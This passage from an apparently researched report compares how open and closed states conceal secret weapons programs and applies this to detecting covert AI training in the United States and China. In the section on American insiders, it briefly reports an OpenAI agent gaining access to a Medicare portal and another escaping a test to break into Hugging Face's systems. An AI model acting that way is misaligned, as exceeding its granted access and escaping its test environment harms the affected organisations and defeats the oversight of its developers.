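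South Africa is the only hider that finished building nuclear weapons. American officials suspected the program for years, and in 1981 the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, told them that the country's nuclear "capacities" were expanding, but they still had little solid information. Narang attributes this partly to South African skill and partly to geography, since the United States did not have good coverage of the Southern Hemisphere. The world had no proof until the government announced the program in 1993.

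Four of the five countries that Narang classes as hiders failed. When they were caught, all four were closed or had barely begun to open. Taiwan had lifted martial law only six months earlier. The fifth, South Africa, had elections and a fairly critical press for its white minority, and harsh secrecy laws for everyone. None of the five was fully open, so comparing them cannot show whether closed states hide worse than open ones. Israel, India and Sweden were democracies that also hid a great deal, but Narang puts Israel under sheltered pursuit and classes India as a sprinter and Sweden as a hedger. A country became a hider in his scheme because it had no powerful protector, and most democracies after 1945 either had one or did not want a bomb.

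A list of countries caught with weapons programs also leaves out the false alarms. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that preceded a study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, reports that the United States overestimated the progress of some nuclear programs and underestimated others. It underestimated Iraq's program in 1990 and overestimated it in 2002. An agency that suspects every hostile dictatorship will be right about each one that has a program, so its correct suspicions are little evidence of its ability to find programs unless it also clears the dictatorships that have none.

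### Wanting a bomb and hiding one

Most statistical work on regime type and nuclear weapons is about which states want them. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) review many studies that found little or no difference between democracies and autocracies. They argue that these studies were wrong to treat all autocracies alike. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader has weakened the army and the ruling party until neither can restrain him. He has an extra reason to want a bomb, because it may deter foreigners from overthrowing him, and few people at home can object to the cost. Way and Weeks find that personalist dictatorships are substantially more likely than other states to pursue nuclear weapons. The result holds under different ways of dating the programs.

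If one type of regime starts more weapons programs than another, it will appear more often in a list of programs that were caught, even if both types are equally good at hiding them. Suppose closed states start twenty programs and open states start five, and rivals catch half of each. The list will then contain ten programs from closed states and two or three from open ones.

The same problem is sharper for treaty violations. Shymanska (2018), in *The "Double Standard" of Nonproliferation*, cites a claim by Sarah Weiner and Daria Azarjew that no democracy without nuclear weapons has ever cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Democracies may keep their word, perhaps partly because they expect to be caught, but it is also possible that some cheated and nobody found out. The record of known violations would look the same in either case. The lack of known violations also leaves very few cases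 of an open state hiding a clear treaty violation. In the table above, only Weimar Germany is an undisputed example, and it had signed its treaty under duress.

### Do large secrets leak?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure how fast secrets leak. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing could not stay secret. He assumed that each of N people has the same small chance p of giving the secret away in a year, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak exposes everything. The yearly rate φ and the chance L of exposure within T years are

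φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L(T) = 1 − exp(−φT)

This is the detection formula from the opening section, with insiders as the only channel. Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) program that collected internet users' data. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades after penicillin became available. In the 1990s Frederic Whitehurst exposed bad forensic science at the FBI.

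The number of people who knew each secret is unknown, so Grimes counted the whole staff of the NSA, the whole present-day officer corps of the Public Health Service and all the FBI's forensic staff. He also assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke. His estimates ranged from 4.09 leaks per million people per year in the PRISM case to 245 in the FBI case, sixty times as many. He used the lowest value throughout so that his assumptions would favor the conspirators.

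The same cases can be compared with the weapons programs by dividing each one's total years of work by the number of people who talked.

| Secret | People counted | Years | Person-years for each person who talked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Dimona | 2,700 | 26 | 70,000 |
| Manhattan Project | 129,000 | 3 | 100,000 or fewer |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 170,000 |
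| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 65,000 | 16 | 1,000,000 |

The Manhattan Project figure is probably too high. It counts four known Soviet informants at Los Alamos: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, whom historians publicly identified in 2019. There may have been more, and the staff was below its peak for much of the time.

A simple test of the model is to multiply its leak rate per person by a program's headcount. A staff of 60,000, roughly the size of the Soviet biological program, should produce about 0.24 leaks a year. It would have about a 2% chance of going 16 years without a leak, yet that is close to what happened. A staff of 129,000 working for three years, as on the Manhattan Project, would have about a 79% chance of at least one leak.

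The published formula gives slightly different answers, 3% and 71%, because Grimes set the expected number of leaks per year equal to the probability of at least one leak in a year, which can never exceed one. This makes little difference for small groups, but it means that no conspiracy, however large, can reach a 95% chance of exposure in under three years. For a moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, Grimes calculated that this would take 3.7 years, while simple multiplication gives 1.8. The same equation appears in his later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

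In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) did correct another mistake. The original formula multiplied the current yearly risk by all the years that had passed, so the calculated chance that the secret had already come out fell when conspirators died, even though that chance cannot go down. He added up the risk year by year instead. The results for a constant number of people, which are the ones used here, did not change.

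The model predicts leaks from the Manhattan Project well but exposure badly. It predicts one or two leaks in three years, and at least four people talked. However, they talked to Soviet intelligence, and the American public heard nothing. The model cannot describe this outcome because it assumes that any leak ends the secret.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022), a philosopher's critique of the model, shows that even leaks to the press often fail to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, said in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who had worked at the agency, also raised the alarm. Little happened until Snowden brought documents. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial to the New York Times and the Washington Post, with no result, and the researchers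 had been publishing their findings in medical journals all along. Hagen wants to protect conspiracy theories from quick dismissal, and some of his other examples, such as supposed confessions about the Kennedy assassination, are much weaker, but he seems right about PRISM and Tuskegee. People talked more often than Grimes's figures imply, but each disclosure was less likely to expose the secret.

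The Soviet result looks like good evidence that a closed state can keep people quiet. It is weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

Most of the Soviet program's staff did not know what it was for. This makes a leak less likely than the formula implies only if the program told a smaller share of its staff than the NSA did, and nobody has good figures for either. If 5,000 of the 60,000 staff knew, using 5,000 in the formula raises the chance of 16 years without a leak from 2% to 72%. But the formula's leak rate is based on the whole staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. If one in twelve knew there too, the rate per informed person is twelve times higher, and the chance goes back to 2%.

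The other reason is that Grimes based his rate on three secrets that all came out. Hagen objects that this omits the secrets that never came out, which nobody can count. Grimes admits that the omission might make his rate too high, but thinks his inflated headcounts more than make up for it. They may not. If nine comparable secrets stayed hidden for each one that leaked, the true rate would be a tenth of his, and the chance of the Soviet program going 16 years without a leak would be about 68%.

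All three scandals are also American, so the model cannot compare regimes on its own. It can only show which programs' records would be surprising if their staff leaked at an American rate. India's record would not be surprising, because 75 people working for two years had less than one chance in a thousand of leaking, and only a 4% chance even at the FBI rate. Even if all 27,000 of Iraq's nuclear staff worked for the full nine years, there was about a 37% chance that none of them would leak, so their silence needs no special explanation. Dimona had about one chance in four of producing a leaker by 1986, and it did produce one. Of the four programs, only the Soviet one has a surprising record. That fits what former staff said about informers and closed borders, but one unusual case with two large unknowns is weak evidence for a general rule.

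### What governments do with what they find

Public exposure also depends on whether the government that finds a program wants to announce it. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson ask why the United States, which wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has sometimes kept quiet about other countries' programs. Their model has three states. One may break a rule. The second, an enforcer, can see whether it does and has either a strong or a weak punishment available. The third, a bystander, sees nothing unless the enforcer publishes its evidence, and then decides whether to keep obeying the rule itself.

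An enforcer can safely publicize a violation if it can make the violator back down, because other states learn that the rule held. If it can't, publicity may lead another state to commit its own violation, because that state needs to defend itself against the first violator or concludes that violations are more common and less disgraceful than it thought. The enforcer should therefore hide violations that it cannot reverse and that other states would react to, and publicize the rest. Carnegie and Carson report that declassified American documents on nuclear programs fit this pattern.

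Israel seems to fit Carnegie and Carson's model well. It already had nuclear devices when Nixon and Meir reached their understanding in 1969, and its neighbors would have had an obvious reason to want their own. The British and American silence about Pasechnik fits less well, since the two governments seem to have been protecting their dealings with Gorbachev. The model also assumes that an enforcer cannot publicize a violation that never happened, because it has to show evidence. Powell's 2003 presentation on Iraq shows that this assumption doesn't always hold, though Carnegie and Carson say that dropping it would not change the basic results.

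In comparisons between regimes, a long gap before public exposure may reflect a rival's decision to stay quiet more than the hiding state's skill. Israel kept its program secret from Washington for much less time than the 29 years in the table.

Shymanska argues that the American response depends on the regime it is dealing with. She sorts twelve states into four groups:

- India, Pakistan and Israel, which in her view faced no considerable pressure.
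- Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which Washington persuaded to disarm with economic and technical help.
- South Korea and Taiwan, allies that Washington coerced and then rewarded.
- Libya, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which it punished heavily.

Her best evidence is that the United States was determined to end the weapons programs of South Korea and Taiwan, which were American allies but also autocracies at the time. She takes this as a sign that democracy may have mattered more than alliance.

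Another explanation is that South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, so Washington could stop them, while it probably could not have made Israel give up finished weapons. Carnegie and Carson's enforcer would treat these countries the same way whatever their political systems. Shymanska's first group is also doubtful, because Kennedy pressed Israel hard over Dimona and fear of American sanctions shaped India's program for years. She leaves out South Africa and all the great powers. That leaves only twelve states, and because the democracies among them are mostly friends of the United States and most of the hostile states are autocracies, the two explanations are very hard to separate.

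Still, her argument has some merit, and public opinion may be part of the reason. She cites a survey by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks in which British and American adults were less willing to attack a nuclear-armed democracy than a nuclear-armed autocracy, and saw the democracy as less threatening. If a government is unlikely to do much about a friendly democracy's program, its intelligence agencies have less reason to spend money looking for one.

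### Undiscovered programs, friends and size

Every count in this section omits undiscovered programs, which are probably not a random sample. If closed states are better at hiding programs, more of their successes will be missing, and the known cases will make them look worse at it than they are. Some programs are known almost by luck, as Sweden's is, or because the government chose to reveal them, as South Africa's did.

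A government's expectations about secrecy also affect which programs it starts. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, studied American attempts to subvert foreign governments during the Cold War, by military means or by interfering in elections. American leaders were less likely to choose covert action over other means when the target country had dense communications networks, apparently because they expected to be exposed. The result held for five measures of those networks. Covert operations abroad differ greatly from weapons research at home, and the data include only operations that the government has since declassified. But the same reasoning applies to weapons programs. In 1971 the Soviet leadership considered its chances of keeping its program secret before expanding it, and a democratic leader presumably does the same.

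If so, the open states' programs in the table were easier to hide than most. India's was tiny and the CIA's was smaller still. A world war justified the Manhattan Project, and a voluntary censorship office helped keep it secret. A large peacetime program that broke a popular treaty would have been much harder to hide in an open state, and perhaps for that reason no democratic government has tried one. The table would then understate how much openness restrains governments, because it omits programs they never started.

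Joseph and Poznansky's finding suggests that the spread of communications technology makes secrecy harder in both open and closed states. It does not suggest that the gap between them closes, because a closed state can have millions of phones and still have no independent newspaper.

Governments can also mislead observers about what caused an event. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis 2025), a working paper, argues that a government sometimes takes an ineffective public step alongside an effective secret one, so that people credit the result to the public step. Its main example is the CIA's operation in Guatemala in 1954. Israel's research reactor at Soreq served a similar purpose. A researcher who relies on the public record will miss cases in which the deception worked.

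States also watch their enemies more closely than their friends. American agencies gave India fairly little attention before its tests of 1974 and 1998, while several governments spent years searching Iraq after 1991, so the two cases are not directly comparable. If a closed state under heavy surveillance hides a program for as long as an open state that hardly anyone is watching, the closed state is better at hiding. But a government deciding whether to cheat cares about its total risk of being caught, which also depends on how closely it is watched. A state that is much harder to spy on can run the same risk as another state if it is watched more closely.

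The programs also differ greatly in size, so it helps to compare those of similar size. Among the small ones, regime type seems to make little difference to secrecy. A few Swedish researchers kept their work secret for 27 years, and Iran's centrifuge workshops stayed hidden for 17. India's scientists kept their secret until their test, and the CIA's toxin might have stayed hidden much longer if Colby had not asked his staff about past misdeeds.

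The large programs look different. The Manhattan Project lost its secret to the Soviet Union in under four years, despite wartime censorship and a cooperative press. The Soviet biological program, with half as many people, ran for about 16 years before a foreign government had proof of it, and Iraq's nuclear program stayed hidden for nine, until Iraq lost a war. This fits the argument about insiders, since a law that protects people who talk, or a border that stops them leaving, matters more when a program has thousands of insiders. There are only three cases, though. Soviet intelligence had also been looking for an American bomb from the start, while Western governments had cut back their work on biological weapons and were not expecting calutrons in Iraq.

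## What secret AI training would have to hide in the United States and in China

The large weapons programs of the past had thousands of insiders. Covert AI training, meaning training an AI model in secret and in breach of an international agreement, might need billions of dollars' worth of equipment but only a few hundred people who understood what it was for. No international agreement limits AI training yet, so there are no violations to study. The evidence has to come from what ordinary training requires and from how companies, officials and employees in the two countries behave now.

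### What training needs

Developers train a large model on thousands of specialized chips, which run for weeks or months and constantly exchange results. Everything this training requires leaves traces, and a state's political system affects some of those traces much more than others.

| What training needs | Traces | Does regime type matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Factory output, sales and shipping records | Little for imported chips, more for chips made at home |
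| Electricity | Power lines, substations, utility records | Not for the load itself, but it affects who can read the records |
| Buildings and cooling | Heat and equipment visible from above, building permits | Not for the view from space, but it does for permits and local news |
| Money | Budgets, company accounts, loans | Yes |
| Researchers and engineers | Leaks, defections, job changes, papers that stop appearing | Yes, more than for anything else |

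A government could train AI secretly in a data center that nobody else knows about, or use a known one and lie about the work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats these as separate problems. It expects inspectors to manage the known sites, because they could monitor every chip there and cut the power if in doubt. This assumes the state lets them in. If it doesn't, photographs of a known data center can't show what its chips are doing, just as photographs could not distinguish Soviet anthrax plants from vaccine plants.

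Outsiders know little about what happens inside American data centers either. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced AI systems to exist first inside the companies that build them. They quote an international safety report's remark that "very little is publicly known" about how companies use their systems internally.

Research is easier to hide than the training that follows it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project to surpass the best existing models would eventually need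 far more chips.

The size of the facility needed for a secret training run depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand chips would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A hundred thousand would reach the highest in nine or ten months. A strict agreement therefore forbids runs that a fairly small facility could finish quickly, while a loose one mostly forbids runs that need a very large facility. Because small facilities leave fewer physical traces, outsiders enforcing a strict agreement have to rely more on people for information, and this is where open and closed states differ most.

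### What sales records and satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, to see how many of the world's advanced AI chips outsiders can account for. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China, under owners it could not name, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

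Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. A separate Epoch catalog of large data centers had located only 15% of the chips, though Epoch did not look for smaller sites. It found candidate sites in public sources and confirmed the details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. Permits and company documents are easier to get in the United States than in China.

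Newly made chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the production records are therefore in open states, whatever the buyer's political system. The exception is chips made in China. If Chinese chipmakers come to supply most of what China uses, the state that may want to hide AI training will also control the production records.

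Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power the equivalent of some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The best clue is the large cooling towers or chillers that a data center of that size needs, which look out of place beside such a small building. The cooling equipment of a data center a tenth that size looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as facilities shrink.

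Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure has little support. It rests on one analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite pictures for data centers. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. An intelligence agency with better pictures and more staff might find smaller sites, and a state that tried to hide a facility might conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be hard to conceal.

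Size also determines how many places analysts would have to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An agency could study the larger sites one by one, which is a much better starting point than American analysts had with the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

Electricity records could narrow the search, but searching them requires the utility's help, whereas a satellite needs no permission and a surveillance aircraft needs access to the airspace. American utilities answer to regulators who publish a good deal of information, while China's grid companies belong to the state. A steady 10-megawatt load would be weak evidence of secret training, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power. The United States alone has at least 137 of them, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

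### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents past the controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and enough to fill 66 facilities of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

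The estimate rests on indictments and press reports. Epoch added up the published allegations and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of this total. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case proves that all of the chips went to China. Without these two cases, the published allegations would have suggested that the smuggling was quite small.

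Epoch estimated total smuggling from the published cases by guessing what share of smuggling comes to light. It used a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The estimate can't show how good governments are at catching smugglers, because it depends on an assumption about that.

Epoch also made a second estimate, from the number of sellers inside China and how much each one sells. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diversion. Some of the same press reports went into both estimates, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The second estimate was possible because China, though a closed state, had no wish to hide the trade, and foreign reporters could learn a lot about it. Chinese law does not forbid the resale of these chips, so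 the sellers advertise. In 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips in China and spoke to 25 of them.

American politics has produced evidence about China as well. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export licensing records on 19 November. According to the records, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, although none had shipped by May. China's rivals can therefore learn about its imports from the exporting country's legislature and courts. Chinese analysts can read the same American records, but they have no comparable Chinese source.

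The US government was slow to act on the missing chips. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, more than six months after the press had reported them missing. Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Epoch's totals also leave out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. American rules generally allowed such rentals until Commerce moved to restrict them in November.

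### Insiders in the United States

Whistleblower laws protect employees from their employers, so they would help most if an American company trained a model in secret against the government's wishes. The main state law, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026), this means a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

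Few people at a company qualify for that protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the act. If the danger breaks no law, the act protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who installs chips or keeps a training run going may well not qualify. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the bill's amendments, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes narrowed eligibility. Under the wording published by FindLaw, protected employees may report only to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, which leaves out newspapers and foreign governments.

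No federal whistleblower law is written specifically for AI employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the general federal whistleblower law covers only government staff, and that protections for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if no law is being broken. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the bill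 does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

An agreement on AI could strengthen protection for whistleblowers even without a new whistleblower law. If Congress made secret training above the limit a federal crime, employees could report it as a violation of law, and existing statutes protect such reports more readily than warnings about danger. The agreement might also include its own whistleblower provisions.

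None of this would help much if the government itself were doing the training, because it would classify the work. Federal law lets people take complaints about classified work to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but not to a reporter or a foreign government, and the Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, a contractor who gave a news site a single classified report in 2017, was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Committee members who knew about the program might object in private, or they might keep the secret, as those who knew about the Manhattan Project did. On paper, an American in a classified AI program could expect little more protection than Vanunu had, though the likely sentence would be much shorter than in China.

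Employees of AI companies have often spoken out without much legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Several public resignations and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 followed.

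Most of these people gave opinions about where the industry was heading. Revealing that forbidden work is going on in a particular building takes more courage, and signing an open letter is poor evidence that someone would do it. Still, someone who will give up a fortune over a general worry might well disclose a clear breach of a treaty meant to prevent what they fear. None of the nuclear programs described earlier had staff who publicly criticized the whole enterprise while it was going on. An employee of an American AI company would probably be more likely to leak than one at Dimona, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

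The companies themselves have been slower to disclose incidents. OpenAI let some time pass before telling the Australian government that one of the company's AI agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Even though the United States has a free press, the Australian government had to wait for the company to tell it.

A better-known incident the same year became public faster because it had a victim. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Secret training need not involve breaking into anyone's computers, so there may be no victim to report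 it.

### Insiders in China

Chinese insiders have fewer people they can tell about a secret program than American insiders do, and they risk more by telling. Under China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, people in posts with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and after they leave such a post there is a waiting period during which the state can stop them from leaving the country. The revision added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. Under the criminal code, passing state secrets to foreigners can bring life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases.

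Beijing seems to have extended some of this caution to private AI companies. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterward that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affect. Travel limits matter because the closed Soviet border did so much to prevent leaks.

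China's border is still far more open than the Soviet one was. Its AI researchers publish in English, and many have lived abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, so foreign intelligence services can approach more people who know them than they ever could for scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. But more than half had studied and worked only in China, so a secret project could probably find enough good people without close foreign ties.

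The party controls the Chinese press, which would not report on a secret AI project. Foreign reporters in China work under surveillance and can lose their visas. Even so, foreign reporters and researchers have found out a good deal. In July 2025, Bloomberg used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to show that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centers in China's western deserts. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University used public procurement records to show that the Chinese military had bought American-designed AI chips.

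Governments can also close such sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Beijing had cut foreign access to several Chinese databases, partly in response to reports like Georgetown's. The sources also mostly cover work that nobody was trying very hard to hide. Local governments publish data center plans because they want investors, and companies file accounts because they want to sell shares. A secret state project would not put out a public tender. At most, outsiders might find a gap in these records that raises suspicion, like the missing American physics papers from which Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

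If a Chinese company trained a model against Beijing's wishes, the state could inspect the company, read its messages and question its staff. The state also already pays rewards to people who report some kinds of corporate wrongdoing. Beijing might well catch such a company sooner than Washington would catch an American one, but it might not tell anyone else.

### When AI does the research

AI companies are trying to automate much of their own research, which could leave fewer insiders to leak a secret project. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This is the company's own figure, and people still supervise the work. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the staff have left. If a quarter did leave, the expected number of leaks would fall by only about a quarter, provided those who left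 were as likely to talk as those who stayed.

A leak would be much less likely if far fewer people knew about the project. Suppose that 1,000 people know about a project that lasts two years, and that they leak as often as the FBI forensic staff in Grimes's study, about once in 3,000 person-years. The chance of at least one leak is then 49%. With 100 people it is 6%, but a project of that size would be very small today. Scher estimates that some tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the best AI systems, and a state making a serious secret effort would want many of them unless machines could do most of their work.

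*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, argues that an AI workforce might keep secrets better than a human one. AI systems do not go home at night or take jobs with competitors, and their owner can record everything they do. Employers could easily impose a degree of control on them that people would resist even in a dictatorship. A few scientists might then direct a very large project. The essay is speculative and calls such a secret project somewhat unlikely.

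If automation let secret training run with fewer people, it would help an American program more than a Chinese one. American insiders are freer to talk, and most of what the press and Congress learn about secret work starts with one of them. China already has other ways of keeping people quiet. The gap between the two states' ability to hide a program would narrow, because the remaining ways to detect one would be mostly physical traces and foreign intelligence.

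Visible chips and power stations help outsiders find a hidden data center, but they do much less to reveal what a known one is doing. They stay visible however few people work there, and automated research may need more of both, because each AI researcher runs on chips. The essay raises this as an objection to its own argument, along with the difficulty of raising money for a secret product. It answers that companies are building enormous data centers anyway, and that those serving customers look just like those doing secret research. An outsider might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but would need good figures on both.

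Scher thinks automating AI research could make secret training harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. Automated researchers are easy to copy and harder to find than human ones, especially if small models can do useful work on ordinary computers. But inspectors could monitor them closely without raising the legal and moral objections that monitoring people this way would raise, though only at sites the inspectors can enter.

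People might not believe a witness who came forward. The essay points out that the public has heard so many excited claims about AI that a researcher who announced a breakthrough would sound like one more enthusiast. Readers who replied to the essay suggested that the researcher would need internal papers or logs as evidence. People believed Snowden's claims about the NSA because he had internal documents.

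In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) argues that human spies will matter more as AI spreads. Mulligan is a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, and the views are his own, not the agency's. He argues that satellite pictures and intercepted messages give less of an advantage over a rival because AI makes them easy for everyone to analyze, but that a well-placed person can still report what leaders intend or what is on a computer with no outside connection. He also expects governments to flood their communications with convincing fakes that only an insider could tell from real messages.

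He thinks AI staff may be unusually open to recruitment because many have mixed feelings about their work. Some would respond to a familiar appeal about which country should win. Others care much more about whether AI will kill everyone, and would want to hear that the government approaching them will handle AI carefully. That assurance could work on a worried engineer in California as well as one in Hangzhou, so it gives neither state an obvious advantage.

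Meeting such a person will get harder, though. Mulligan describes how AI can search camera footage for the habits of suspected spies and pick out a brief encounter in the street. Both countries have access to this technology, but a state that already films its cities and answers to no court can use it more freely. Fabricating stories will also get easier. Curveball, the refugee who made up Iraq's mobile germ factories, had to rely on his imagination, but a fabricator today can use an AI model to produce organization charts and photographs. A rival might receive more reports of secret training and trust each of them less.

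Mulligan, a former case officer, argues that each remaining human source becomes more valuable as fewer people have access to secrets, though he concedes that the total value of human sources falls. His background may incline him to this view. The logic is sound, but it does not make a source any easier to find. If only thirty people know a project's purpose, each would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, but a security officer can watch all thirty.

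## Calculating each state's chance of being caught at covert AI training

Any estimate of a state's chance of being caught at covert AI training rests on judgment, because there are no violations to study yet. The most detailed published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040.

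In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power to secret sites before the United States got unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group has 80% confidence in this range, which assumes that China begins a year before the deal, that its government is competent at hiding chips, and that the American government is competent at carrying out the plan. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's middle estimate is about 1.5 million.

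Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most AI chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips this way. The two countries would then move these chips into licensed data centers that both could audit, and place inspectors in chip factories to track new ones.

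He also says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in licensed sites, and that China could be equally confident about American chips. Neither claim follows from the group's range, which is a share of the world's computing power and covers only a Chinese effort. If China held a tenth of the world's computing power, 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's own. China can also read American permits, court records and newspapers, so the share that an American government could hide could well be lower.

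The range is the amount China could set aside at the start, not a chance of detection, and the group treats later discovery separately. It thinks a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered eventually, and it is more confident of this by 2040, when it expects good lie detectors and better ways to monitor AI. Team members disagreed about covert projects while writing, and the group says it is still quite uncertain.

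In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month and that a cheating country needs w months to gain a decisive advantage. The chance of catching it in time is then 1 − exp(−mw), the formula from the opening example with the channels combined. Gan gives both countries the same rate. No published model appears to give open and closed states different rates, so those in the next example are invented.

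### An illustrative calculation

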